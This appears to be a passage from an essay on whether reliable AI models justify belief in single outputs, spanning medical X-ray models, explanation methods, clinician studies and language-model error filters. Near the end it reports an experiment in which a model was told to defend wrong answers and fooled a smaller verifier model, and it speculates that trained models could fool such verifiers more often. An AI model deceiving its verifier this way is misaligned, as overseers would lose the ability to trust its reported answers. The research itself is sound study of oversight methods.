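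### When two forecasters disagree

The choice of group would be less worrying if different sensible choices led to similar answers. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023), Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein argue that the answers must be similar with enough data. They agree that nobody can know an individual probability, but they prove that two forecasters who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing about a substantial share of individuals.

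Suppose that two models estimate the risk that a "clear" label is wrong. On 1,000 scans with follow-up, one model's estimates are all 10% and the other's are all 2%. The disagreement defines a group of scans in which the models' owners can count the errors. The true error rate must differ from at least one of the estimates by 4 percentage points or more. If 30 of the labels prove wrong, the rate is about 3%, so the first model's estimates are about 7 points too high. Its owner lowers them by 7 points, which makes the model more accurate. The owners then look for the next group on which their models disagree.

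Each round reduces the squared error of one of the models, as in multicalibration, so the rounds must end. The forecasters then have two models that are at least as accurate as the originals and give nearly the same estimates for nearly all patients. They don't have to agree on whether smoking or age is the right category. This is a good answer to the worry that the table above leaves the GP free to choose any number.

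However, the number the models agree on may not be the patient's true risk. Two models that ignore smoking may both estimate 0.5% for everyone, which leaves no disagreement to resolve. A third model that takes smoking into account could show that both are wrong about smokers, but only if someone builds it. The procedure also stops when the remaining disagreements concern too few patients to test. If the models still differ on one scan in 1,000, a clinic with 10,000 labelled scans has about ten on which to compare them. A patient with a very unusual scan is likely to be among the cases where the models disagree, and they may still give her very different risks.

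## What a reliable model entitles its user to believe about one answer

The GP has to decide what to believe about the patient's label even though nobody can say what her true risk is. People often have to make such decisions. A nurse who reads 39 degrees on a thermometer can reasonably believe that a child has a fever, knowing only that such thermometers are usually right. Some philosophers argue that a reliable model entitles its user to believe its output in the same way, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

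### The argument from reliability

Process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1970s, holds that whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it. A belief that comes from careful looking is justified, unlike a guess, because careful looking usually leads to true beliefs. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) extended the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way no human can retrace. On their account, staff are still justified in believing that a given dose is right, because the program reliably gets doses right.

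For the X-ray model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. The X-ray model is a reliable process in this clinic.
3. The GP believes that this scan is clear because the model labelled it clear.
4. So the GP is justified in believing that this scan is clear.

The conclusion is about a single output, although the evidence for the second premise comes from thousands of others. But the conclusion is much weaker than a guarantee, because a justified belief can be false. If the model wrongly clears one scan in 300, the GP who receives that label is as justified in believing it as the GPs who receive the other 299. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore attribute reliability to the process rather than to any single use of it.

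Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that accuracy alone does not make a process reliable, and also asks whether the model's concepts fit established science and whether a wider community has tested and criticised it. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people with a criminal conviction or a warrant against them from everyone else. It would rank a random photo from the first group above one from the second about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.954). When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

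Durán holds that this does not justify anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects it with the curve of a mouth, whereas radiologists can explain why a tumour casts a shadow. A stricter reliabilist could object that if the network kept its success rate on new faces, its outputs would be as well supported as a thermometer's. The objection is fair, but the lack of a theory makes continued success unlikely. The network may have picked up some quirk of the collection that Wu and Zhang's checks missed and that would not recur elsewhere.

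The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different difficulty. A face-recognition program with an excellent record may wrongly place one innocent person at a crime scene. The error barely changes the success rate, yet Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough for us to stop calling the program reliable. Durán replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors occur when some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch fits this account. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, and nobody had adequately checked it against the new rocket's flight path, on which one number grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it.

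The reply fits a missed tumour less well. A model with a known error rate will miss some tumours even if its developers did everything properly, so there may be no gap in the evidence. Safety engineers can answer Humphreys more directly by setting a separate, stricter limit for the most harmful errors, as Durand and colleagues do for a wrong pitch reading on the runway approach.

### Which process has to be reliable

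The second premise is that "the X-ray model" is a reliable process, but that is only one description of how the GP arrived at the belief. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that this choice of description undermines the whole theory. In their example, a woman called Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and Smith's looking belongs to many types. It is a case of seeing, of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid barrier, since a window is one. People are good at identifying trees by their leaves but generally bad at identifying them behind solid barriers.

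The same is true of the GP's belief. The GP formed it by using the model, by using the model on a slightly blurred scan, and by accepting what a computer reports, and each of these methods has its own success rate. Choosing among them is like choosing a reference class, except that the choice determines whether the GP's belief is justified as well as what number to attach to it.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general rule instead of picking a convenient type for each case. The rule must give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. It must not reach those verdicts by building justification into the type, for instance by naming "belief based on adequate evidence" as the relevant type. They consider types taken from common sense, from science and from the context of the conversation, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".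 Habits are a typical failure, because someone who always judges a philosophy article by its last paragraph will form justified beliefs about some articles and unjustified beliefs about others through the same habit.

Not everyone accepts that this refutes reliabilism. In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa offers a solution and notes a suggestion that every major theory of justification faces the problem, which would mean it gives no reason to prefer a rival theory. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman considers someone who forms beliefs from the output of an AI system. Such systems are typically reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible ones, so he argues against measuring reliability across every possible use. IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, shows how local the range can be.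 According to Durán, when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement, despite its success in the United States.

In safety assurance, the developer fixes the range before anyone uses the model by stating which version of the component the evidence covers, in which operational design domain and for which role. This rule is general and doesn't depend on a verdict about any particular output. It does less well on the condition that its verdicts be sensible. If the domain allows slightly blurred scans, the rule entitles the GP to believe a "clear" label even when the GP can see on the screen that the scan is blurred.

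The natural solution is to treat the entitlement as a default that further information can cancel. Ferrario and colleagues call the reasons that reliability gives "defeasible" in this sense. The GP may then rely on the label until they learn that the scan belongs to a group on which the model does worse. Error bounds and run-time monitors matter to the argument because both can supply such information. However, no rule about what to believe can protect the GP from a flaw that nobody has noticed. If the model regularly misses one kind of faint tumour, for example, nothing cancels the entitlement, and the GP will be justified in believing a wrong label.

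The description of the process also has to include the GP. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that a computer's output becomes a belief only after a person interprets it. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. Similarly, a GP who reads "clear" as "nothing abnormal is visible" will be right more often than one who reads it as "no cancer". Tests of the model alone therefore cannot establish the second premise, which requires testing the model together with the people who use it.

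### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

A high success rate might still be the wrong kind of support for a conclusion about one individual, a problem lawyers have long worried about. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a taxi that forces a woman off the road one night. Red Cab owns six of the ten cabs in town that night, and Green Cab owns the other four, so it is 60% likely that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident. Civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, yet most people think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay on that evidence alone.

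Thomson's explanation is that the market share has no causal connection with the accident. An eyewitness who reports a red cab is different because, if she is right, the cab's colour caused her to say so. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test, sensitivity, in 2012. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if we would probably not have had it had the claim been false. If a green cab had caused the accident, Red Cab would still have owned six of the ten taxis, so the market share fails the test. A good eyewitness passes because she would probably not have reported a red cab in that case.

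By either test, the label on an X-ray is closer to the eyewitness than to the market share. The patient's own lungs produced the image, and the image produced the label. A program that called every scan clear would be different. Its label would usually be right, but it would be the same whatever the patient's lungs looked like. Developers can see the difference if they count errors separately for sick and healthy patients. Suppose that 30 of the X-ray model's 200 errors are missed disease and 170 are false alarms. The model then clears 10% of the sick patients and about 98% of the healthy ones. Among patients of whom 3% are sick, a "clear" label lowers the risk of disease to

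$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.10}{0.03 \times 0.10 + 0.97 \times 0.98} \approx 0.3\%.$$

After a "clear" label from the program that clears everyone, the risk is still 3%. The GP also cannot simply apply the figure from the test to this patient. If one in ten patients with the same symptoms has the disease, the model's "clear" label leaves a risk of about 1.1%.

Sensitivity also varies with the size of the tumour. If the patient had had a large tumour, the model would very probably have flagged her scan, so the "clear" label is good evidence that she doesn't have one. But the model would also have labelled the scan "clear" if she had had a tumour too small to show, so the label is no evidence against a tumour that small.

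An error bound from an uncertainty wrapper is more like the market share, because developers would have counted the same errors in their calibration scans whatever was in this patient's chest. But the bound is meant to help the GP decide how much weight to give the label, not to replace it. A record of past mistakes would do the same for an eyewitness's testimony, and courts accept evidence that bears on a witness's reliability, such as short-sightedness.

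The comparison with law fails because courts and doctors make decisions for different purposes. Enoch and colleagues argue that courts should avoid purely statistical evidence because it weakens the incentive to obey the law. In a well-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. If a court could hold any spectator liable because most sneaked in, a person deciding whether to pay would gain nothing by paying. Tumours do not respond to incentives, so this reason does not apply in medicine. A court also has to find for one side or the other, whereas a doctor can acknowledge a 1% risk and order another test. Doctors routinely use group statistics, for example to decide at what age to offer screening, without wronging anyone.

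One lesson from the courts does carry over. David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin argued in 2014 that expert witnesses often slide from a finding about a group to a conclusion about an individual. They want judges to consider separately whether the general finding is sound, for example that stress makes eyewitnesses less accurate, and whether the expert has a valid way of telling that stress made this witness less accurate. A good scientist may be able to testify reliably only to the first. In the clinic, the developer's evidence and the regulator's approval of the product cover only the general finding. Somebody still has to check that the patient belongs to the population tested and that the scan is of normal quality.

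Durán and Jongsma call a justified belief necessary but not sufficient for acting. Their example is an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Doctors can accept its prediction and still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

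Schmidt and Blatt go further, holding that the stakes determine how reliable a process must be to justify belief at all. In the GP's case, the two positions lead to the same action. If a missed tumour is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, it is reasonable to stop investigating when the risk of disease is below about 0.5%. After a "clear" label, the average patient's risk falls below this threshold, to 0.3%, but the risk for the patient with the cough is still 1.1%.

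### Whether an explanation is evidence

Explanation methods are meant to show why the model cleared this particular scan, which error rates cannot show. Some score how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and others look for a similar input that would have received a different output.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) tested how far such methods can support a safety case. Their model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, they expose the patient to complications such as pneumonia. The researchers chose a neural network because it distinguished patients who were ready from those who were not more accurately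 than models that people can read directly. It scored 0.923 on the ranking measure that Wu and Zhang used, against 0.827 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula.

They then used explanation methods for three purposes, the first of which was to check the training data. They trained one version of the network with patients whose breathing tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours, and one without them. For a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed, they calculated which training cases had most pushed the prediction in the wrong direction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube reinserted, and the researchers left that whole group out of the training data.

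The second purpose was to check the network's reasoning against medical knowledge. On average across all patients, the inputs that mattered most were the level of sedation, the oxygen concentration of the air supplied and the ventilator's mode. Ethnicity, sex and age mattered little. Clinicians confirmed that they would expect this.

Both results are about the model as a whole. The third explanation concerned one patient, a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means "continue ventilation". A search program found three altered versions of her record that would have reversed the prediction. Each changed at least five of the 25 inputs, which the researchers took as a sign that the prediction was robust. This is much weaker evidence than the robustness certificates available for some image classifiers, because the search did not rule out a smaller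 change that would also reverse the prediction.

The altered records are more useful for what they draw attention to. All three include a successful trial of breathing without support, for which the patient's real record had no result. A doctor who notices this can run the trial and learn something new about the patient, whether or not the network's reasoning was sound. All three also include a lower setting for one of the ventilator's pressures. This part of the explanation could mislead, because staff choose that setting, and lowering it might change the prediction without making the patient any readier to breathe alone.

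Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. Nobody had used the network on patients, and the researchers expected it to need clinical trials first.

Durán and Jongsma also report a more basic criticism by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation constructed after the fact must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. They add that the tool that produces the explanation is usually opaque too, so a user who trusts it is still relying on something opaque. Experiments support these criticisms for some tools. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Several popular explanation methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of the images.

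Even a faithful explanation may fail to reveal an error. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, describe workshops in which British regulators, clinicians and data scientists examined a network that predicts heart attacks from synthetic patient records. The network wrongly placed one low-risk patient in the high-risk group with 97% confidence. According to the explanation, it did so because the patient was over 75 and had a history of stroke, kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, which are all sound medical reasons.

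Explanations are often more useful for discrediting an output than for confirming it. Durán recalls a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Anyone who learns that it labelled a picture "wolf" because of the snow has good reason to ignore the answer. An explanation that pointed to the animal's ears would not have shown whether the answer was right.

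We can measure, at least in principle, how much a sensible explanation adds to the evidence that a label is right. Suppose that 20 labels in 1,000 are wrong, and that a doctor finds the explanation sensible for 90% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. Among labels with a sensible explanation, 16 out of 898 are wrong, or 1.8%, hardly better than the original 2%. If the doctor found the explanation sensible for only 20% of the wrong labels, the error rate would fall to about 0.5%, and the explanation would be real evidence about the output. An explanation used this way works like a run-time monitor, and somebody has to establish its error rate on past cases.

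In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes that hospitals in England file explanations of individual cases as evidence in the safety documents they already keep. The only worked example is a simulated warning system for sepsis. Such records could help an investigator after an accident, but they can't count as evidence that outputs are correct until someone shows that wrong outputs tend to come with worse explanations.

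### What doctors do with the advice

Many arguments for using imperfect models rely on a person to notice the mistakes. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, for example, holds that reliability alone cannot morally justify deploying a model where the stakes are high, and calls for robust human processes as a "wrapper" around its outputs. Researchers have tested whether people can catch such mistakes by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

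In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. They read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Their accuracy was 73% without help. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over.

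About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted areas of the X-ray. These should have exposed the biased model, because it often relied on the wrong part of the image. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference of about two points between the groups could easily be due to chance. Based on the figures for clinicians who saw no explanations, the harm from one biased prediction cancels the benefit of about four ordinary ones.

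A study published in 2024 by Drew Prinster and colleagues is even closer to the GP's situation. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and how confident the AI appeared. They also randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. One marked the suspicious area on the patient's own image, and the other showed similar images from earlier patients.

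When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were right 92.8% of the time, and those who saw the earlier images were right 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The marked area also led physicians to accept advice more quickly, whether or not the advice was correct. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether an explanation is better than none. The AI's stated confidence did not noticeably change how sure the physicians were of their own diagnoses.

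Doctors can also make too little use of a model. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's probability for each possible finding on a chest X-ray, the kind of figure an error bound is supposed to provide. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded in 2023 that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital will usually do better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have them work together.

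Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For a randomly chosen half, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations.

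Another possible remedy is to have doctors reach their own judgement first, as the prostate laboratory does by hiding the software's result behind a button. Alattal and colleagues tried this order in a pilot study with the heart-attack model. Eight clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients before seeing the model's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. Most clinicians disagreed with the model about six patients, and in five of these cases they switched to its answer. This improved their results overall, because most had been overestimating the risk of healthy patients, but in one case they gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. All eight said the explanations made them more confident.

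The pilot had no control group, and its organisers picked the cases by hand, so its numbers do not show how often this would happen in practice. It does show that making a judgement beforehand does not always protect against it. The researchers did not report how the clinicians would have done with the prediction alone, so it is unclear whether the explanation, the model's stated confidence or the prediction itself persuaded them.

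These experiments exaggerate the danger because their participants received wrong advice far more often than a good model would give it, and worked on written cases with no real patient, no colleagues and no chance to order another test. But they may also understate it, because participants had no time to get used to a model that is nearly always right. Doctors who regularly use AI may also lose skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

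Ferrario and colleagues cite wider evidence for this, a 2024 analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. People with AI help often did better than people alone. But on tasks that involved a decision or prediction, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, and neither explanations nor confidence figures reliably changed this. Ferrario and colleagues add that a hospital can tell whether the combination is working only afterwards, when it knows the true diagnoses. A doctor who overrules the model cannot know at the time whether doing so will help in that case.

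For a safety case, the damage is easy to calculate. Take again the X-ray model and the radiologist who each miss one cancer in ten, and together only 1% if their misses are independent. Now suppose that the radiologist sees the label first and, as in the study by Prinster and colleagues, is right only 23.6% of the time when the advice is wrong. The pair then misses

$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.236) \approx 7.6\%$$

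of cancers. The same radiologist with the same eyesight provides almost eight times less protection, purely because of when the label appears on the screen.

A developer who names the GP as the final safeguard therefore needs to know how many of the model's errors GPs catch. To measure this, the clinic could slip a few scans with known tumours and false "clear" labels into the GPs' ordinary work, as airport security services do with images of weapons, and count how many the GPs question. Asking GPs whether they trust the model or find its explanations helpful would not provide that number. Most GPs would probably question very few of the labels, since they see a label or a report and are not trained to read the image. If so, the safety argument has to rest on the model's error rate and on safeguards that do not depend on anyone doubting the label, such as the clinic booking an appointment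 in six weeks for every patient whose cough persists.

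## Whether any of this carries over to language models without a fixed task

The X-ray model has one job and gives one of two answers. Suppose the GP also uses a general-purpose language model, and in one morning asks it to summarise a hospital letter, check whether two drugs interact and explain a test result to a patient. Paterson and colleagues require a role, an environment and a set of hazards for every safety claim, and they wrote AMLAS mainly for conventional models. Nobody can list the hazards of a model that attempts whatever its user asks. An average error rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of requests, which changes whenever people find a new use for the model.

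It is hard to say what counts as an error in a single output when that output is a page of advice. A label is right or wrong, but the page can contain 19 true statements and a false one. If each statement is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 statements has a $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, chance of being entirely right. How much an error matters in the other answers depends on which statement is wrong, since a wrong drug dose may do harm but a wrong date for the drug's approval does not.

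### Asking the same question several times

In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a method called semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The system asks the question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. A language model then groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy in its simplest form is

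$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

If ten answers about a drug's starting dose all give 5 mg, the entropy is 0, even if the wording differs. If five give 5 mg, three give 10 mg and two give 20 mg, it is about 1.03. If all ten give different doses, it is about 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question collections, including one biomedical collection. On average, a randomly chosen right answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time. For a similar measure based on wording alone, the figure was 69%.

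The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, and Farquhar and colleagues did not intend it to. If most of a model's training text is older than a change in the recommended dose, all ten answers may give the old dose. An experiment in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives an idea of how common repeated errors are. They put 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions (an entropy of zero), and the agreed answer was wrong on 12 of them (8.5%). The most common answer was wrong on 37.5% of the other 56 questions.

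Unanimity is therefore evidence that an answer is correct, but it only halved the overall error rate of 17%. Asking 800 times instead of eight would measure the variation in the model's answers more precisely, but the 12 unanimous errors would probably remain.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

Another approach is to edit the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into separate claims, score each one and delete those that score below a threshold. They use conformal prediction to set the threshold so that, on average, everything left in the answer is true for a chosen share of questions. One of their scores is the number of times a claim reappears when the model answers the same question again from scratch.

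Suppose developers have 19 calibration questions, and people have marked every claim in the model's answers as true or false. Each claim's score is the share of ten fresh answers that contain it. For each question, the developers record the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if there is none, and they sort the 19 results from lowest to highest. For a target of 90%, they need the result at position $(19+1) \times 0.9 = 18$. If that result is 0.7, the system will keep only claims that score above 0.7.

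A patient now asks whether to worry about a cough that has lasted six weeks, given that the chest X-ray was clear. The model's answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Score | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear chest X-ray makes lung cancer less likely | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Most coughs clear up within a few weeks | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| A chest X-ray can miss lung cancer | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| See your doctor again if the cough persists | 0.5 | Yes | No |
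| Nobody needs a second X-ray within a year | 0.2 | No | No |

The patient reads, "A clear chest X-ray makes lung cancer less likely, and most coughs clear up within a few weeks." Both statements are true, so the filter worked as designed, but it deleted the two sentences that would have sent the patient back to the doctor. Those sentences scored low because the model included them in only some of its answers, which is a poor reason to doubt them.

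Something similar happened in the original experiment. GPT-4's answer listed four people called John Estes and included a warning that it was hard to give details of the right one without more information. The filtered answer omits the warning and describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a user asking about another John Estes gets accurate information about the wrong person.

The result also depends on how the system divides the text into claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) leaves open what counts as one claim and uses a language model to split the text. If "take 5 mg twice a day for a week" is one claim, the filter keeps or deletes all of it. If it is three claims, the filter may delete "twice a day" and keep the rest.

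### How much of a medical answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's claims by hand for 50 questions from each of three collections. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering out about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering out about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from 78% to 93%.

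Medical questions have proved harder. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. With a target of 90%, the original filter deleted almost the whole answer. They then chose a separate target for each question that would keep about 70% of the claims. For the shingles question the target was 63%, and the filter kept nearly all of the answer.

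The method calibrates its stated levels, and can do so within chosen groups of questions. But at a level of 63%, more than one in three answers may contain a false claim, which gives a patient little reassurance.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results on these medical questions. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the system combines their estimates. Starting with the most probable claim, it adds claims as long as the product of their probabilities stays at or above a threshold. With estimates of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims. The full method also adds a little randomness at the boundary. Calibration sets the threshold separately for each group of questions and corrects for estimates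 that are too optimistic.

All three methods met their targets on average, but they kept very different shares of the claims:

| Target | Mohri and Hashimoto's filter | Cherian and colleagues' filter, with a fixed target | Noh and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

Even the best filter deletes half of an answer to keep 90% of answers free of false claims. These answers came mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer, better models need less filtering. If slightly more than 90% of a model's answers contain no false claim before filtering, a filter with a 90% target deletes almost nothing. A hospital that wants 99% would still lose more of each answer to filtering.

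Filtering claims out of an answer can't add anything the model left out. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes calibrating how the model generates answers, on the grounds that deleting claims afterwards often leaves the answers incomplete or unhelpful.

Some of the success rates also overstate how well the filters work, because an empty answer counts as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that high targets produce many empty answers, and they recommend reporting the success rate excluding them. For example, if a filter empties 40 answers out of 100 and ten of the others contain a false claim, the success rate is 90%, but 17% of the non-empty answers contain a false claim.

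The guarantee also depends on who judges whether the claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves, but Cherian and colleagues needed thousands of labels, so they had GPT-3.5 judge whether a reference answer supported each claim. Language models had written some of the reference answers. A guarantee calibrated on such labels covers only agreement with the reference answers, which may be wrong.

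### Questions unlike the calibration questions

A hospital can at least collect calibration scans for an X-ray model from its own machines. The developers of a general-purpose model don't know what its users will ask next, and the guarantee holds only on average, over questions like those they calibrated on.

Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter on medical questions that the language model found easier, then tested it on harder ones. The target was for 80% of the filtered answers to be free of false claims, but only 65% to 77% were, depending on the group. Reweighting the calibration questions to resemble the harder ones raised the range to 75% to 84%. But calculating the weights required a sample of the questions that users would ask.

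Replacing the model can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues set a threshold using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and that share fell sharply. Calibrating on answers with the same proportion of planted falsehoods raised it again but left many more answers empty, and in practice nobody would know the right proportion.

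### Cross-examining the model

Sedoc and colleagues had one language model test another's answers in a procedure they call prover-verifier deliberation. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five claims in support. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the claim that looks weakest. If challenged, the prover has to defend its answer or change it. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. It can pass the remaining questions to a person or a stronger model.

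They tried this on the 198 science questions, known as GPQA Diamond, and on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test with expert questions from many fields:

| Prover and verifier | Test | Answers reported | Correct among reported | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
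| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The method worked best with the two GPT-5.4 models. The Gemini pair's reported answers were similarly accurate, at 97.3%, but over 90% of the answers it held back were also correct, so the verifier did little to separate right from wrong. On the harder test, the Claude pair's reported answers were wrong more often than those it held back, although the difference is small and could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that Haiku, the verifier, challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess.

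The harder test has 147 questions on biology and medicine. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported answers to 46% of them, and half of those answers were wrong.

Repeating the question is a strong alternative to cross-examination. When Sedoc and colleagues made Haiku issue at least one challenge before accepting an answer, the system reported answers to 65% of the questions, and 89.9% of those were correct. Sonnet answered unanimously on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct, though this took eight calls to the model instead of about six. The two methods catch different errors. Haiku refused to accept eight of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet had given unanimously. When all eight samples agreed and Haiku also accepted the answer, 103 of 107 answers were correct. That is probably the most useful result in the study, because cross-examination can expose some of the repeated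 errors that sampling misses.

These percentages could easily change. A follow-up, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), gives different figures for the same Claude pair on GPQA Diamond, with 108 answers reported and 93.5% of them correct.

The procedure resembles the interactive proofs behind self-proving models, but nobody has proved a limit on how often its verifier accepts a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a proof needs each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover responds.

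Their example is a language model that claims to have made a conference schedule without conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random against the records. If there are 100 requirements and one of them fails, a correct check exposes the conflict with a probability of 1 in 100. Suppose that the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, and that the others always pass. To keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, the organiser needs $n$ passed checks such that

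$$(1 - 0.9 \times 0.01)^n \leq 0.05,$$

which is about 330. In that time the organiser could go through the whole list three times, so the guarantee is expensive even here. For medical advice, nobody has a complete list of requirements to draw from.

When the verifier is itself a language model, its chance of catching a false claim is unknown. Zhang and colleagues instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the 198 science questions, and Haiku accepted 12 of them. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones. These rates are averages over particular questions and ways of arguing. A model that learned in training to get its answers accepted might find arguments that fool the verifier much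 more often.

### Narrowing the use or updating the safety case

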